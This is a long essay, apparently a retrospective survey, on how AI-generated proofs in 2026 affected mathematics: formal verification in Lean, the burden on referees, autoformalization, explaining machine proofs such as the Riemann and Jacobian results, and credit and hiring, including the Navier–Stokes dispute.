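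Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code and estimates that in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that Lean had checked the conjecture, but a reader who saw the code beside the paper might easily assume it had.

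In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven experts in formal proof say that many of the written and formal versions differ "in subtle or significant ways". They also say most of the written versions are impenetrable, which makes them harder to compare with the formal ones.

Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts do not establish a very low error rate, because people had not checked all the manuscripts. Five weeks after the release, Buzzard wrote that nobody had systematically tested even the papers with Lean code, though he had no reason to think the tests would fail.

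Alex Townsend of Cornell University suggested that OpenAI should have released the formally verified papers first and the rest separately, with a request for help. Mathematicians organised much of the help themselves. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, postdocs, professors and enthusiasts to improve the papers, and asked for volunteers to review the changes in each field. Johannes Schmitt, who works with AI on his own research, also helps to improve papers that AI produced by helping to run this project.

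### The load on referees

As a rough illustration, if 58% of the 722 October papers lack formal proofs, referees would have to check about 419 by hand. At 20 hours each, this would take about 8,400 hours, or between four and five working years.

The figure of 20 hours per paper is an assumption. Some of the papers are closely related, so a referee who has read one could check the next one faster, but a proof as long as the Acuavivas' longest could easily take more than 20 hours. The calculation also assumes that no paper with Lean code needs a referee. Including the 38 or so papers whose code doesn't cover the main theorem would add about 760 hours.

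Five working years of checking would be a small load if the whole profession could share it, but only a few specialists can judge any one paper, and they already have their own research and refereeing to do. The model took about three hours of computation to produce an average result, compared with the 20 hours assumed for checking one, and the company could run the model on many problems at once.

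AI produces results faster than people can check and understand them, a problem known as the verification bottleneck. In October, the Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic promised $15 million in money and resources, partly to address it.

### Autoformalization

A referee has to check every line of an ordinary proof. If AI can translate the proof into Lean, Lean's kernel does most of that checking. This has become practical very quickly. The figures below come from Hales and Quanta Magazine.

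| Project | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture, formalized by people | About 500,000 lines | About 20 work-years |
| Large parts of a topology textbook, January 2026 | 130,000 lines | Two weeks |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions, March 2026 | About 500,000 lines, later cut to about 200,000 | Announced about a week after the 8-dimensional case |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September 2026 | 13 million lines | 11 days |
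| Fermat's Last Theorem again, November 2026 | Not given | 30 hours |

The translations were not always reliable. In May, researchers at Meta announced that they had formalized large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks, but the result was full of errors. Experts were satisfied with the September proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and later with Axiom's formalizations, which include the classification of finite simple groups.

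Mathematicians outside the AI companies can use the method too. Mitchell Taylor took a Lean course in the autumn of 2025, which he describes in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026). He missed several lectures and says he was probably the worst student, but about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check with confidence that AI had formalized his papers correctly. He and his colleague Jaume de Dios Pont had two joint papers formalized in Lean within a month of starting, and more than a dozen people in their research community have since done the same.

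Taylor also uses formal proofs while he is still working on a paper. A long paper on differential equations might have five or six parts that have to fit together at the end. If Lean has already confirmed one part, he can take more risks with the others. Autoformalization is part of working with AI here, because it helps a mathematician work on a question he chose.

If AI formalized all 419 papers and checking each statement took an hour, the human work in the earlier calculation would fall from about 8,400 hours to 419, or roughly a quarter of a working year. The hour is another assumption, and for some theorems it would be far too low.

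Stating the Riemann hypothesis formally needs only definitions that Mathlib already has. The Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, needs much more. At the time of Buzzard's post, a proposed formal statement alone, without a proof, depended on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 finite simple groups that fit into none of the infinite families.

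Formal proofs can also leave people with code they don't want. Avigad and colleagues report that the company Math, Inc. used AI to finish a formal proof of a sphere-packing theorem that a group of mathematicians had been working on. The group tried to clean up the company's code, found that it wasn't worth the effort, and decided to discard it and redo the work properly, still with plenty of help from AI. The code had shown that the theorem was correct, which hardly anyone had doubted, but the mathematicians wanted definitions and lemmas they could reuse.

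By contrast, the formal version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was very useful for checking it. Avigad and colleagues say there seems to be little doubt that the result is correct, even though the written proof is mostly incomprehensible.

### Journals and arXiv

Many of the papers sent to journals and preprint servers have no formal proof. A Lean proof can spare a referee the line-by-line reading, but an editor still needs somebody to judge whether the result is new and worth publishing. The flood of AI-generated papers that Avigad described in November therefore takes up journals' time even when the mathematics is right.

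arXiv's moderators, who screen papers without refereeing them, have also had trouble keeping up. On 1 October the server limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". These figures cover every subject on arXiv, so they don't show how much of the growth was in mathematics.

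Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, a record at the time (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, November 2026). October is a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%. The cap may have slowed the growth, but one month is too short a time to tell.

Most mathematicians write far fewer than two papers a month, so the limit mainly affects people who submit unusually often. It does not cover papers posted elsewhere. One submitter would have needed 30 years to post OpenAI's 722 manuscripts under the limit, but the company had put them on GitHub, a code-sharing site with no such limit.

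### Whether people will go on checking proofs

Programs already do much of the checking. For the Riemann proof, they tested every step, compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and cross-checked the result with other kernels. People wrote the comparison file, ran the machines and vouched for the definition. As autoformalization gets cheaper, there will be less reason to ask a specialist to spend weeks looking for errors such as a wrong sign.

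Checking the statement will probably remain a human task for longer, though programs are beginning to help with that too. One method is to test a definition by what can be proved from it. Volunteers combined the Riemann proof with an existing formal proof to obtain Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. It would be hard to get that result from a badly wrong definition of the zeta function.

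Sometimes the proof itself is evidence that the code states the theorem correctly. Buzzard says this is by far the strongest evidence for Axiom's version of the classification theorem, which gives a complete list of the finite simple groups. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. This reasoning does not help if the mistake makes the list too broad, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

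People also need to check a definition only once, because every later proof can use it after experts have approved it for Mathlib. The work of checking could therefore shrink as the library grows, unless AI adds definitions faster than people can read them, as it may already have done in Tau Ceti. An AI could also compare formal definitions with textbooks. But if a company announces a major proof, mathematicians will want someone other than the company's own model to confirm what the proof shows.

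Checking proofs may therefore be a temporary way for mathematicians to work for AI. There was a great deal of checking in autumn 2026 because AI had become good at writing proofs before most of those proofs came with complete formal versions. Most of the work that remains will probably be expert work on definitions, which takes far fewer hours than refereeing every paper.

Formal checking does much less to help people understand the proofs. Alpöge writes that he has not yet mastered large parts of his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

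## Explaining machine proofs and choosing what to ask next

If AI finds the proofs and programs check them, mathematicians can still explain the results to each other and decide which questions to ask next. By December 2026 some were explaining AI's proofs, usually with AI's help. The idea that people should keep choosing the questions rested more on argument than on experience.

### Why a correct proof may teach nobody anything

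Mathematicians read proofs to learn methods they can use on other problems. A formal check can settle whether a theorem is true without showing anyone the method. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis in November: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

Written proofs can be just as unhelpful. OpenAI's October manuscripts included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is hard to do even slightly better than a standard method of approximation. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for years. *The Mathocalypse*, by her husband (Aaronson, 2026), reproduces the messages she sent him on the night of the release. She thought the manuscript read like the work of someone on psychedelics and found it impossible to follow without AI. She asked Astra,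 an OpenAI model, for two basic properties of a central component, and it pieced them together from claims scattered across the manuscript.

Tao finds that AI often explains trivial points at length and rushes through the most interesting part of an argument. Alpöge gives an extreme example. Theorem 1 in the long prose draft of the Riemann proof began with the statement that a real number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½.

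Smoother writing might not solve the problem. Tao argues that when people write up a proof, the hard parts leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. If AI removes these traces, the text becomes easy to read but hard to learn from. Tao learned how the analyst Jean Bourgain thought by working through papers that he found very frustrating when he was young, though readers who gave up on those papers might have preferred more polished ones.

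In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis distinguishes "official" mathematics, where reasoning is either valid or invalid, from "secret" mathematics, the mental techniques people use to make sense of it. A Lean file contains only official mathematics.

The geometer William Thurston wrote in 1994 that mathematicians succeed when their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math", and that they have no quota of theorems to meet. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, similarly calls human understanding the product of mathematical work and theorems its residue. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, say that an argument must be intelligible and give people insight to count as a proof.

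That definition seems too strict. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they now hold without the assumption, whether or not anyone understands why. Mathematicians also relied on the four-colour theorem and the classification of finite simple groups long before 2026, although nobody expects one person to hold either proof in mind, as Moradifam (2026) points out in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*. But an unexplained proof gives people very little to adapt to the next problem.

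### What digestion involves

Tao uses the term "proof digestion" for the work of turning a correct proof into shared knowledge. Someone has to find the idea that makes the argument work and separate it from the routine steps. Others then shorten the proof and see how far it generalises, as the nine mathematicians did with the unit distance result. They also connect it to known theory, which includes crediting the people whose ideas it uses and finding other problems it might solve. Finally, they teach it in talks, surveys and textbooks.

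Some machine proofs need translating before they can be explained. In early 2026, two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle, jointly produced a Lean proof that settled Erdős problem 728. Moradifam recounts that a mathematician named Sothanaphan then turned the code into an ordinary written argument.

Tao thinks the last stage, in which mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality and connect it to related ones, is the most valuable. For the earlier stages, he proposes that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. Judging by his own account of how much he still had to learn, Alpöge could not yet have given such a talk in November.

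### Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample

The three formulas in July's Jacobian counterexample did not show why the determinant was constant or why three points were sent to the same point. Within two days, other mathematicians had explained the example geometrically, and Tao had rewritten the explanation on his blog, What's new, using as little advanced algebra as he could.

Tao builds the map by multiplying polynomials. Take a linear polynomial *L* and a quadratic polynomial *Q* in two variables, *s* and *t*:

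- *L* = *as* + *bt*
- *Q* = *cs*² + *dst* + *et*²

The map takes the pair (*L*, *Q*) to the cubic *LQ*. Reversing it would mean recovering *L* and *Q* from the cubic. But a typical cubic of this kind has three different linear factors. Any of them could have been *L*, with the product of the other two as *Q*, so three different pairs give the same cubic and the map is not reversible.

However, it is reversible near any pair in which *L* is not a factor of *Q*. A small change to *L* and *Q* moves each of the three factors only slightly, so one can still tell which of them is *L*. Tao requires that *a*²*e* − *abd* + *b*²*c* = 1, which ensures that *L* is not a factor of *Q*, because the left-hand side would then be 0. The condition also removes a trivial ambiguity by ruling out the pair 2*L* and *Q*/2, which has the same product as *L* and *Q*.

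This explains why the determinant is constant. If a map is reversible near every point, its Jacobian determinant is never zero. Here the determinant is a polynomial, and over the complex numbers, which Tao uses, a polynomial that is never zero must be constant. The thousand or more cancellations that made the bare formula look miraculous therefore all result from the map being reversible near every point.

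The conjecture concerns ordinary three-dimensional space, but *L* and *Q* together have five coefficients. The condition above removes one degree of freedom. Tao removes another by fixing one coefficient of the cubic, which requires *ad* + *bc* = 1. That leaves a three-dimensional set of pairs, and he has to show that polynomial formulas can convert it into ordinary space and back.

If *a* is not zero, one can choose *a*, *b* and *c* freely, and the two equations determine *d* and *e*. If *a* is zero, the equations become *b*²*c* = 1 and *bc* = 1, so *b* and *c* must both be 1 while *d* and *e* are free. Tao finds coordinates that join the two cases smoothly. Writing the multiplication map in those coordinates gives Fable's formula, apart from trivial changes of variable. The three points that Fable's map sends to (−1/4, 0, 0) are the three ways of choosing *L* from the factors of *s*²*t*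 − ¼*t*³, which are *t*, *s* − ½*t* and *s* + ½*t*.

There are three essentially different ways to cut the pairs down to three dimensions, and only one of them produces a set equivalent to ordinary space. Tao could verify this by calculation but still had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen took a different approach in *Jacobian Conjecture* and explained less. They could account for which terms appear in the formula, but not for their coefficients.

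Tao's version lets mathematicians experiment with features such as the degrees of the polynomials, although it doesn't show how Fable found the map. He described the work as an exercise for himself and used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations. Explaining an AI's result counts as working for AI under the definition used here, even though nobody asked him to do it and he chose what to understand.

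### Retelling the Riemann proof

Explaining the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a much larger job, and Alpöge still has to understand parts of the argument himself. He writes that he brought two ideas together and guided Claude to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. His announcement includes Claude's timeline of the discovery. He says that where Claude was the expert, he is partly paraphrasing an AI summary that "might make zero sense". He promises to study the argument, speak about it and write it up properly, and he expects others to simplify it quickly.

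Alpöge first said that the prose draft he withheld was 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real length was 60,000 pages. At ten pages an hour, one person would still need 6,000 hours to read it, or more than three working years.

Alpöge does describe one central idea. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials replace whole numbers. One such proof, by Stepanov, depends on multiplicity, the sense in which a double root counts twice. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum over primes up to *X*, it suggested a chain about √*X* long. Alpöge expected mathematicians to "fall out of their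 chairs" at that length.

Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and links 107 statements in it to the Lean code. The overall route has three parts:

- Number theory shows that certain weighted sums over primes stay below a ceiling throughout long ranges, from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), for arbitrarily large *Y*.
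- Analysis shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would be incompatible with that ceiling.
- The symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left of the line as well.

Almost all the difficulty is in establishing the ceiling. Mathematicians understand the other two parts well.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written the longest guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), with Claude, Codex and Gemini. He posted 164 pages the day after the announcement and 265 pages the day after that. The draft works through the simplest case in full and shows how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality. It reduces that inequality to 13 further statements in classical language but proves none of them outright, so it does not prove the inequality.

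Other people are making the Lean code easier to follow. Luke Sernau, with colleagues and Claude, produced a compact edition and a readable edition of the shortened proof. Sernau recommends the readable edition to readers, although at about 300,000 lines it is four times as long as the compact one.

On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) drew on the work of Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein to give a short derivation of the hypothesis, but left a key arithmetic bound unproved. So two weeks after the announcement, people could read how the hypothesis follows from this bound, but the only complete account of the bound itself was in Lean.

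Readers should also be cautious with some of the maps. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* colours the files by field, using a classifier whose labels match a language model's only about half the time. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares how widely human and AI proofs draw on different fields, but warns that he is not a mathematician and that he generated the comparison automatically. These maps may help a reader find a part of the proof, but not understand it.

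Mathematicians have also begun teaching the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre for Thorne's talk on 1 December. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Rubinstein's pace of 265 pages drafted in two days suggests that AI could shorten this considerably, though getting number theorists to absorb those pages is harder than drafting them.

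### Deciding which questions matter

Mark Braverman of Princeton thinks mathematicians should claim a second job, deciding what mathematics is for. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) observes that they used to rely on difficulty to decide this, though it was an imperfect guide. A theorem mattered if it overcame a barrier that had defeated everyone else. Difficulty is no longer a useful guide once machines can overcome such barriers on demand.

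Logic cannot decide which theorems matter either, since all theorems are equally true and most have no direct application. Braverman concludes that a theorem's importance comes from the value people give it, and that they are entitled to change their minds. If someone invented alchemy and gold lost its value, he writes, nobody would accuse appraisers of unfairly changing their standards.

In *Math after AI*, published on Windows on Theory in August, Boaz Barak warns that anyone who hopes AI cannot pose problems, write explanations or build theories is "bound to be disappointed". He also points out that proving theorems was not always the most prized work in mathematics. Sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians won jobs in equation-solving duels, and Euclid is famous largely for organising known results.

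Barak sees lasting roles for people in education, in following their curiosity and in keeping results understandable. He argues that curiosity matters because nobody can predict which mathematics will be useful. In 1940 G. H. Hardy wrote that no one had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity. Number theory later became essential to public-key cryptography, and relativity to GPS. If AI alone chose the questions, it could take decades to find out whether it had chosen badly.

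If AI learned to ask better questions than people, Buzzard's view that machines are bad at asking them would be out of date, but Braverman's argument would still hold. Braverman already accepts that AI may propose good questions and help evaluate them. He argues that it cannot decide what matters to people, just as an excellent travel agent cannot decide where a customer wants to go.

Choosing what to ask next might not keep many mathematicians busy, because a small committee could read a list of AI's proposals and approve the best. Braverman answers that a community can judge credibly only when plenty of its members are actively doing mathematics. That is plausible, because someone who has never struggled with a subject will find it hard to tell which questions would teach people something. But the argument doesn't settle whether "plenty" means most of today's mathematicians or a tenth of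 them.

People could also keep the formal right to choose which questions to ask while AI shapes their choices. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026) calls this danger "means reshape ends", meaning that mathematicians may come to value whatever the technology can do. The October release shows how this might happen. Volunteers organised themselves to improve papers on the problems that OpenAI's model had solved, which were not necessarily the ones they would have picked.

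Barak's case depends less on who asks the best questions, because he expects AI to ask good ones. But his argument from uncertainty would weaken as AI built up a record of choosing questions, and it supports keeping some people in research without establishing how many. His argument from education holds up better, because a society that wants to stay in control of powerful AI needs people who understand mathematics, whether people or AI prove the theorems.

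The evidence on whether AI can build theories is mixed. Moshkovitz says the Unique Games proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code", so AI can create new mathematical objects when a proof needs them. But Zador notes that the Riemann proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. Neither case shows AI building a theory that people adopt for their own work.

Predictions about what AI will be unable to do have been unreliable so far. Zador recalls Tao saying on a podcast in October that the Riemann hypothesis was beyond current AI, and suggesting that people and AI might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge announced the proof five weeks later.

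### Doubts about both jobs

Even if explanation is valuable, someone has to fund it, and Ethan Sussman, a postdoc at Northwestern University, doubts that the profession has ever seriously tried to. *Only Anatevka* (Sussman, 2026) discusses a petition which warned that when AI proves a result first, mathematicians working on it "may be forced" to abandon their projects, whatever insights their own approach might bring. "Forced by whom?" Sussman asks. If mathematicians valued understanding as much as they say, a second proof that explained more would still be worth finishing.

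Sussman's point is partly hopeful, since mathematicians can change incentives they created. Barak adds that the way society pays for mathematics has changed before, from noble patrons to academies and universities, and that teaching will remain important. But universities mostly pay people to teach settled mathematics, which is different from paying hundreds of experts to digest new proofs.

AI may also take over the work of explaining proofs. Anthropic says that Claude volunteered to write up its August result on the zeta function and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) predicts that where papers now say "the proof is left to the reader", a language model will supply a justification that people can read and computers can check. Moshkovitz was already relying on AI to explain a paper that AI had written.

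The usual reply is that people have to understand things for themselves. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates being about 50% more productive at mathematics with AI, even though AI can do some tasks in minutes that used to take hours. As long as doing mathematics includes understanding it, the human brain limits the pace. This is a good reason to expect people to keep studying proofs, but a weaker reason to expect jobs explaining them, because a reader with a patient and accurate AI tutor needs a human one less.

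These roles are also easier to recommend from a permanent post. Tao, Braverman and Barak built their reputations under the old system. A postdoc who spends a year explaining a machine's proof may have no theorem to show a hiring committee. Tao wants the profession to give more weight to digestion and less to being first, and Commelin and colleagues want students to have a say in how their training changes. But until departments act on such proposals, early-career mathematicians would bear most of the risk of following the advice.

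Many mathematicians did not enter the field to explain someone else's proofs. Barak writes that his favourite activity was to sit with a blank sheet of paper and think, and that he shares both the excitement and the grief that others feel about AI. In *The Branch and the Wish*, Vishnoi worries that proofs will become better and more abundant while the human activity that used to produce them becomes harder to protect.

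András Juhász of Oxford, who also fears for his job, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand and explore the subject. But he says they should not keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. Barak points to chess, which is thriving although computers play it better than any human. Chess players, however, unlike many mathematicians, don't depend on universities to pay them for making discoveries.

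AI had just solved Moshkovitz's own problem, but in her messages that night she could still imagine a mathematical world that would be "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas", with AI helping to check those ideas and carry them out.

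## Credit, publication and hiring when proofs are cheap

Mathematicians get credit for being the first to prove a theorem, and other people use that credit to judge them. A hiring committee that cannot follow a candidate's paper can still reason that few people could have written it. AI made that reasoning much less reliable in 2026. By December, mathematicians had proposed many replacements but adopted hardly any.

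### What a paper tells a hiring committee

A paper helps a hiring committee only if strong candidates are more likely than weak ones to have one. Suppose 100 strong and 100 weak candidates apply, and 80 of the strong ones and 20 of the weak ones have a paper in a good journal. Knowing that a candidate has such a paper then raises the chance that they are strong from 50% to 80%.

Now suppose that AI raises the two rates to 95% and 85%. Then 95 strong and 85 weak candidates have a paper, so having one raises the chance that a candidate is strong from 50% to only 95 in 180, or about 53%. A paper is weaker evidence because the ratio of the two rates has fallen from 4 to about 1.1, even if the papers are as good as ever.

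Not having a paper still counts against a candidate nearly as much as before, even though having one has become very weak evidence in their favor. In the first case, 20 strong and 80 weak candidates have no paper, so a candidate without one has a 20% chance of being strong. In the second case, 5 strong and 15 weak candidates have none, so the chance is 25%. Early-career mathematicians therefore have a reason to produce papers with AI, even if they dislike it and committees learn little from the result.

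These rates are invented, but an experiment from July suggests which way the real ones are moving. Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, describes how Ronnie Cheng finished a paper in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics, and gave the same project to an AI system called Danus before releasing the paper. Danus had no access to the paper but wrote an equivalent proof. Weinreich considers Cheng's paper typical of most research mathematics. Danus did not have to find a question that could be answered, because Cheng had already done that. But a committee that saw only the proof would have had trouble telling whether Cheng or Danus wrote it.

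If committees had counted only theorems that AI could not prove, their standard would have changed several times during 2026. A student who chose a problem in 2025 because it seemed too hard for AI might see AI solve it before finishing the thesis.

Some authors now document that their ideas came before the breakthroughs. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) includes a disclosure statement that its authors began in April 2025, had the main ideas by February 2026 and presented them in at least three talks that spring. It also lists the seven lemmas and propositions that OpenAI's models helped to prove near the end. People who attended the talks can confirm the dates, so the statement restores some of the information that a paper used to carry. Someone who began a PhD in September 2026 and has no ideas from before the breakthroughs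 can't provide this evidence.

### Bessis's theorem economy

Credit for proving theorems was a poor measure of some kinds of ability even before AI. Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, calls this credit system the "theorem economy". He says that under its unwritten rules, definitions are worth nothing, "expository work counts negative", and the best jobs go to the people who proved the hardest theorems.

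David Bessis uses his own career as an example. The main theorem of what he calls his most innovative preprint took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions, and finding them was the real achievement. He never submitted the preprint to a journal. He then used one of the definitions to settle a well-known conjecture about reflection groups, which permanently raised his standing. Bessis calls the David who solved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions, whom he considers the better mathematician.

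Credit can also stop people from doing useful work. Bessis once announced a theorem on the last slide of a conference talk and never wrote out the proof. He hoped some young mathematician would, but by claiming the result he had removed the reward for doing so. AI companies can now remove that reward for hundreds of problems at once. In The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*, he asks what incentive anyone will have "to sort out the mess" after somebody casually tweets a major proof. That tweet was hypothetical, but in July Dmitry Rybin, a start-up founder, told ChatGPT to "do a breakthrough" and kept prodding it when it failed. He tweeted the resulting counterexample to a hypothesis about network flows while watching a film with friends.

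Bessis makes a good case for rewarding definitions and exposition, but a committee would find them harder to judge than theorems. Even someone outside the field can see that other people have failed to solve a famous problem. The value of Bessis's definitions became clear only as others used them, eventually in a 700-page book, which is too long a wait for a postdoc on a two-year contract.

### Judging people instead of papers

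Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want mathematicians to give up "ownership culture", in which people compete to be first to prove a theorem, gain a lasting claim to it, and use their publication lists to win jobs and prizes. They argue that individual credit loses much of its meaning if AI does most of the work. They want committees to use talks, oral exams and sustained conversation to assess candidates' understanding, judgment, vision and ability to communicate. Recommendation letters would still matter, but they should come from people who know the candidate well.

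Etingof's (2026) summary of *Mathematics of the Future* adds that a theorem proved with heavy AI help should count as much as one proved without it. This makes sense if a committee judges the person directly, because it then need not police their use of AI.

Weinreich argues nearly the opposite, that departments should reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI and give more weight to AI-free papers in promotion decisions. Committees can't see what a candidate typed into a chatbot at home, so the rule would favour anyone willing to lie. If committees could tell which papers were AI-free, those papers would regain their old value as evidence.

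Talking to candidates takes far more time than reading publication lists. If 300 people applied for a post and three committee members spent an hour with each, the interviews would take 900 hours in total, or half a working year. Interviewing a shortlist of 20 would take 60 hours, but the committee would first have to reject 280 people on the basis of papers and letters, the stage of hiring that AI has damaged most.

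An interview can be useful even if it is less informative than a paper used to be. If 70% of strong candidates and 40% of weak ones impressed the interviewers, a good impression would raise the chance that someone is strong from 50% to 64%. That is lower than the 80% in the first example but much higher than 53%.

Bias is a more serious objection. Interviewers may be swayed by accent, confidence or resemblance to themselves, and letters based on personal contact favour people whose supervisors are well connected. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, recalls that eighteenth-century mathematicians began writing proofs for an anonymous reader, and that mathematics became a way for people like Joseph Fourier, a tailor's son, to rise in society. Sophie Germain, barred from the École Polytechnique because she was a woman, used a man's name to follow one of its courses from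 the lecture notes. A department that stopped relying on written work would make it harder for outsiders to get noticed.

AI can write a candidate's slides and rehearse likely questions with them, but it can't easily answer for them at a blackboard. Cheating is easier in a video interview. A candidate who can handle unexpected questions in person understands the subject, even if they learned it from AI.

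Written exposition is much easier to fake. Moritz Kaßmann, a German mathematician, wants careers to depend more on clear explanation, building communities and opening new directions, according to a Chinese news report, DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). But if AI can write a good survey article, the article, like a theorem, is weak evidence of its author's ability. Weinreich compares mathematicians who pass on AI's explanations of AI's proofs to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to get one win or two draws, but the result doesn't measure the novice's ability. Credit for exposition would be better evidence if it depended on lectures or on whether other people had learned something.

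Weinreich also proposes replacing authorship with "co-ownership". Anyone who showed the understanding expected of an author could claim a share in a paper, even years after publication. The demonstration would be hard to fake but extremely slow, because explaining a whole paper to a sceptical audience often takes an entire graduate course, by Weinreich's estimate. Journals could manage such demonstrations for only a small number of papers.

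An in-person talk followed by long questioning seems the most practical way to choose from a shortlist, but none of these proposals gives committees a quick and fair way to draw up the shortlist.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

According to Gamburd, a published theorem used to announce the result, identify the people responsible and show that they understood it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper announced the result, but its title page lists only "OpenAI" as author. An anonymous Belgian researcher objects in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that this hides who came up with the strategy and what the company's researchers and AI agents each did.

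The published background is fairly clear. Tristan Buckmaster and the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) both trace the strategy to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The society also credits Fan Zheng, and OpenAI's paper cites their work. The dispute is mainly about what Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had done but not yet published. The dates below come from OpenAI and The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026).

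- 15 August: Buckmaster and Alpöge obtained breakdown results for two related sets of fluid equations, including the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Lean confirmed the first AI-generated proof a week later, and they began turning the arguments into readable papers.
- 1 September: OpenAI heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved and set its new model to work on all the open ones.
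- 3 September: Buckmaster, having heard that news of their progress had reached OpenAI, wrote to a mathematician there.
- 5 September: OpenAI's agents found their proof.
- 6 September: Buckmaster spoke to OpenAI's researchers.
- 8 September: Both sides announced their results, 12 hours apart.

The two sides disagree about the conversations. Buckmaster says Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI proposed a paper on the company's proof that would name Buckmaster as its author and leave out Alpöge because he worked at Anthropic. He also says Bubeck asked him why he would ruin his career by going public. Bubeck called the accusations false and inflammatory. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority, and it does recognise their priority on the Euler equations with an outside force.

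Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI's proof also used a smooth outside force. Live Science quotes him as saying that "almost nobody else" he knew of was working on that approach. The official prize problem has four versions, two of which allow such a force. OpenAI says that it gave every version to some of its agents, and that the agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have learned the strategy from published papers. None of this rules out a leak, but the agents could have reached the approach without one.

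According to the Belgian researcher, using confidential drafts would be a serious breach, and acting on a tip that a particular strategy was promising would be unfair given the company's resources, but finding the proof independently would be legitimate. The public evidence does not show which of these happened.

OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour prompted it to start. In the past, hearing that a rival had solved a problem was little use to someone who needed years to catch up. OpenAI needed about 88 hours and computing power that its executives estimated cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Buckmaster and Alpöge lost time because they wanted their papers to be readable, so they were at a disadvantage in the race for doing work that many mathematicians now want to reward.

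### Credit in the Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI handled its October proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory differently, giving the material to a committee of five outside experts chaired by the physicist David Gross. On 3 November the committee was still checking that the definitions in the Lean code were the standard ones. Its statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), says that the earlier work the construction builds on "is not properly credited". It also says the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

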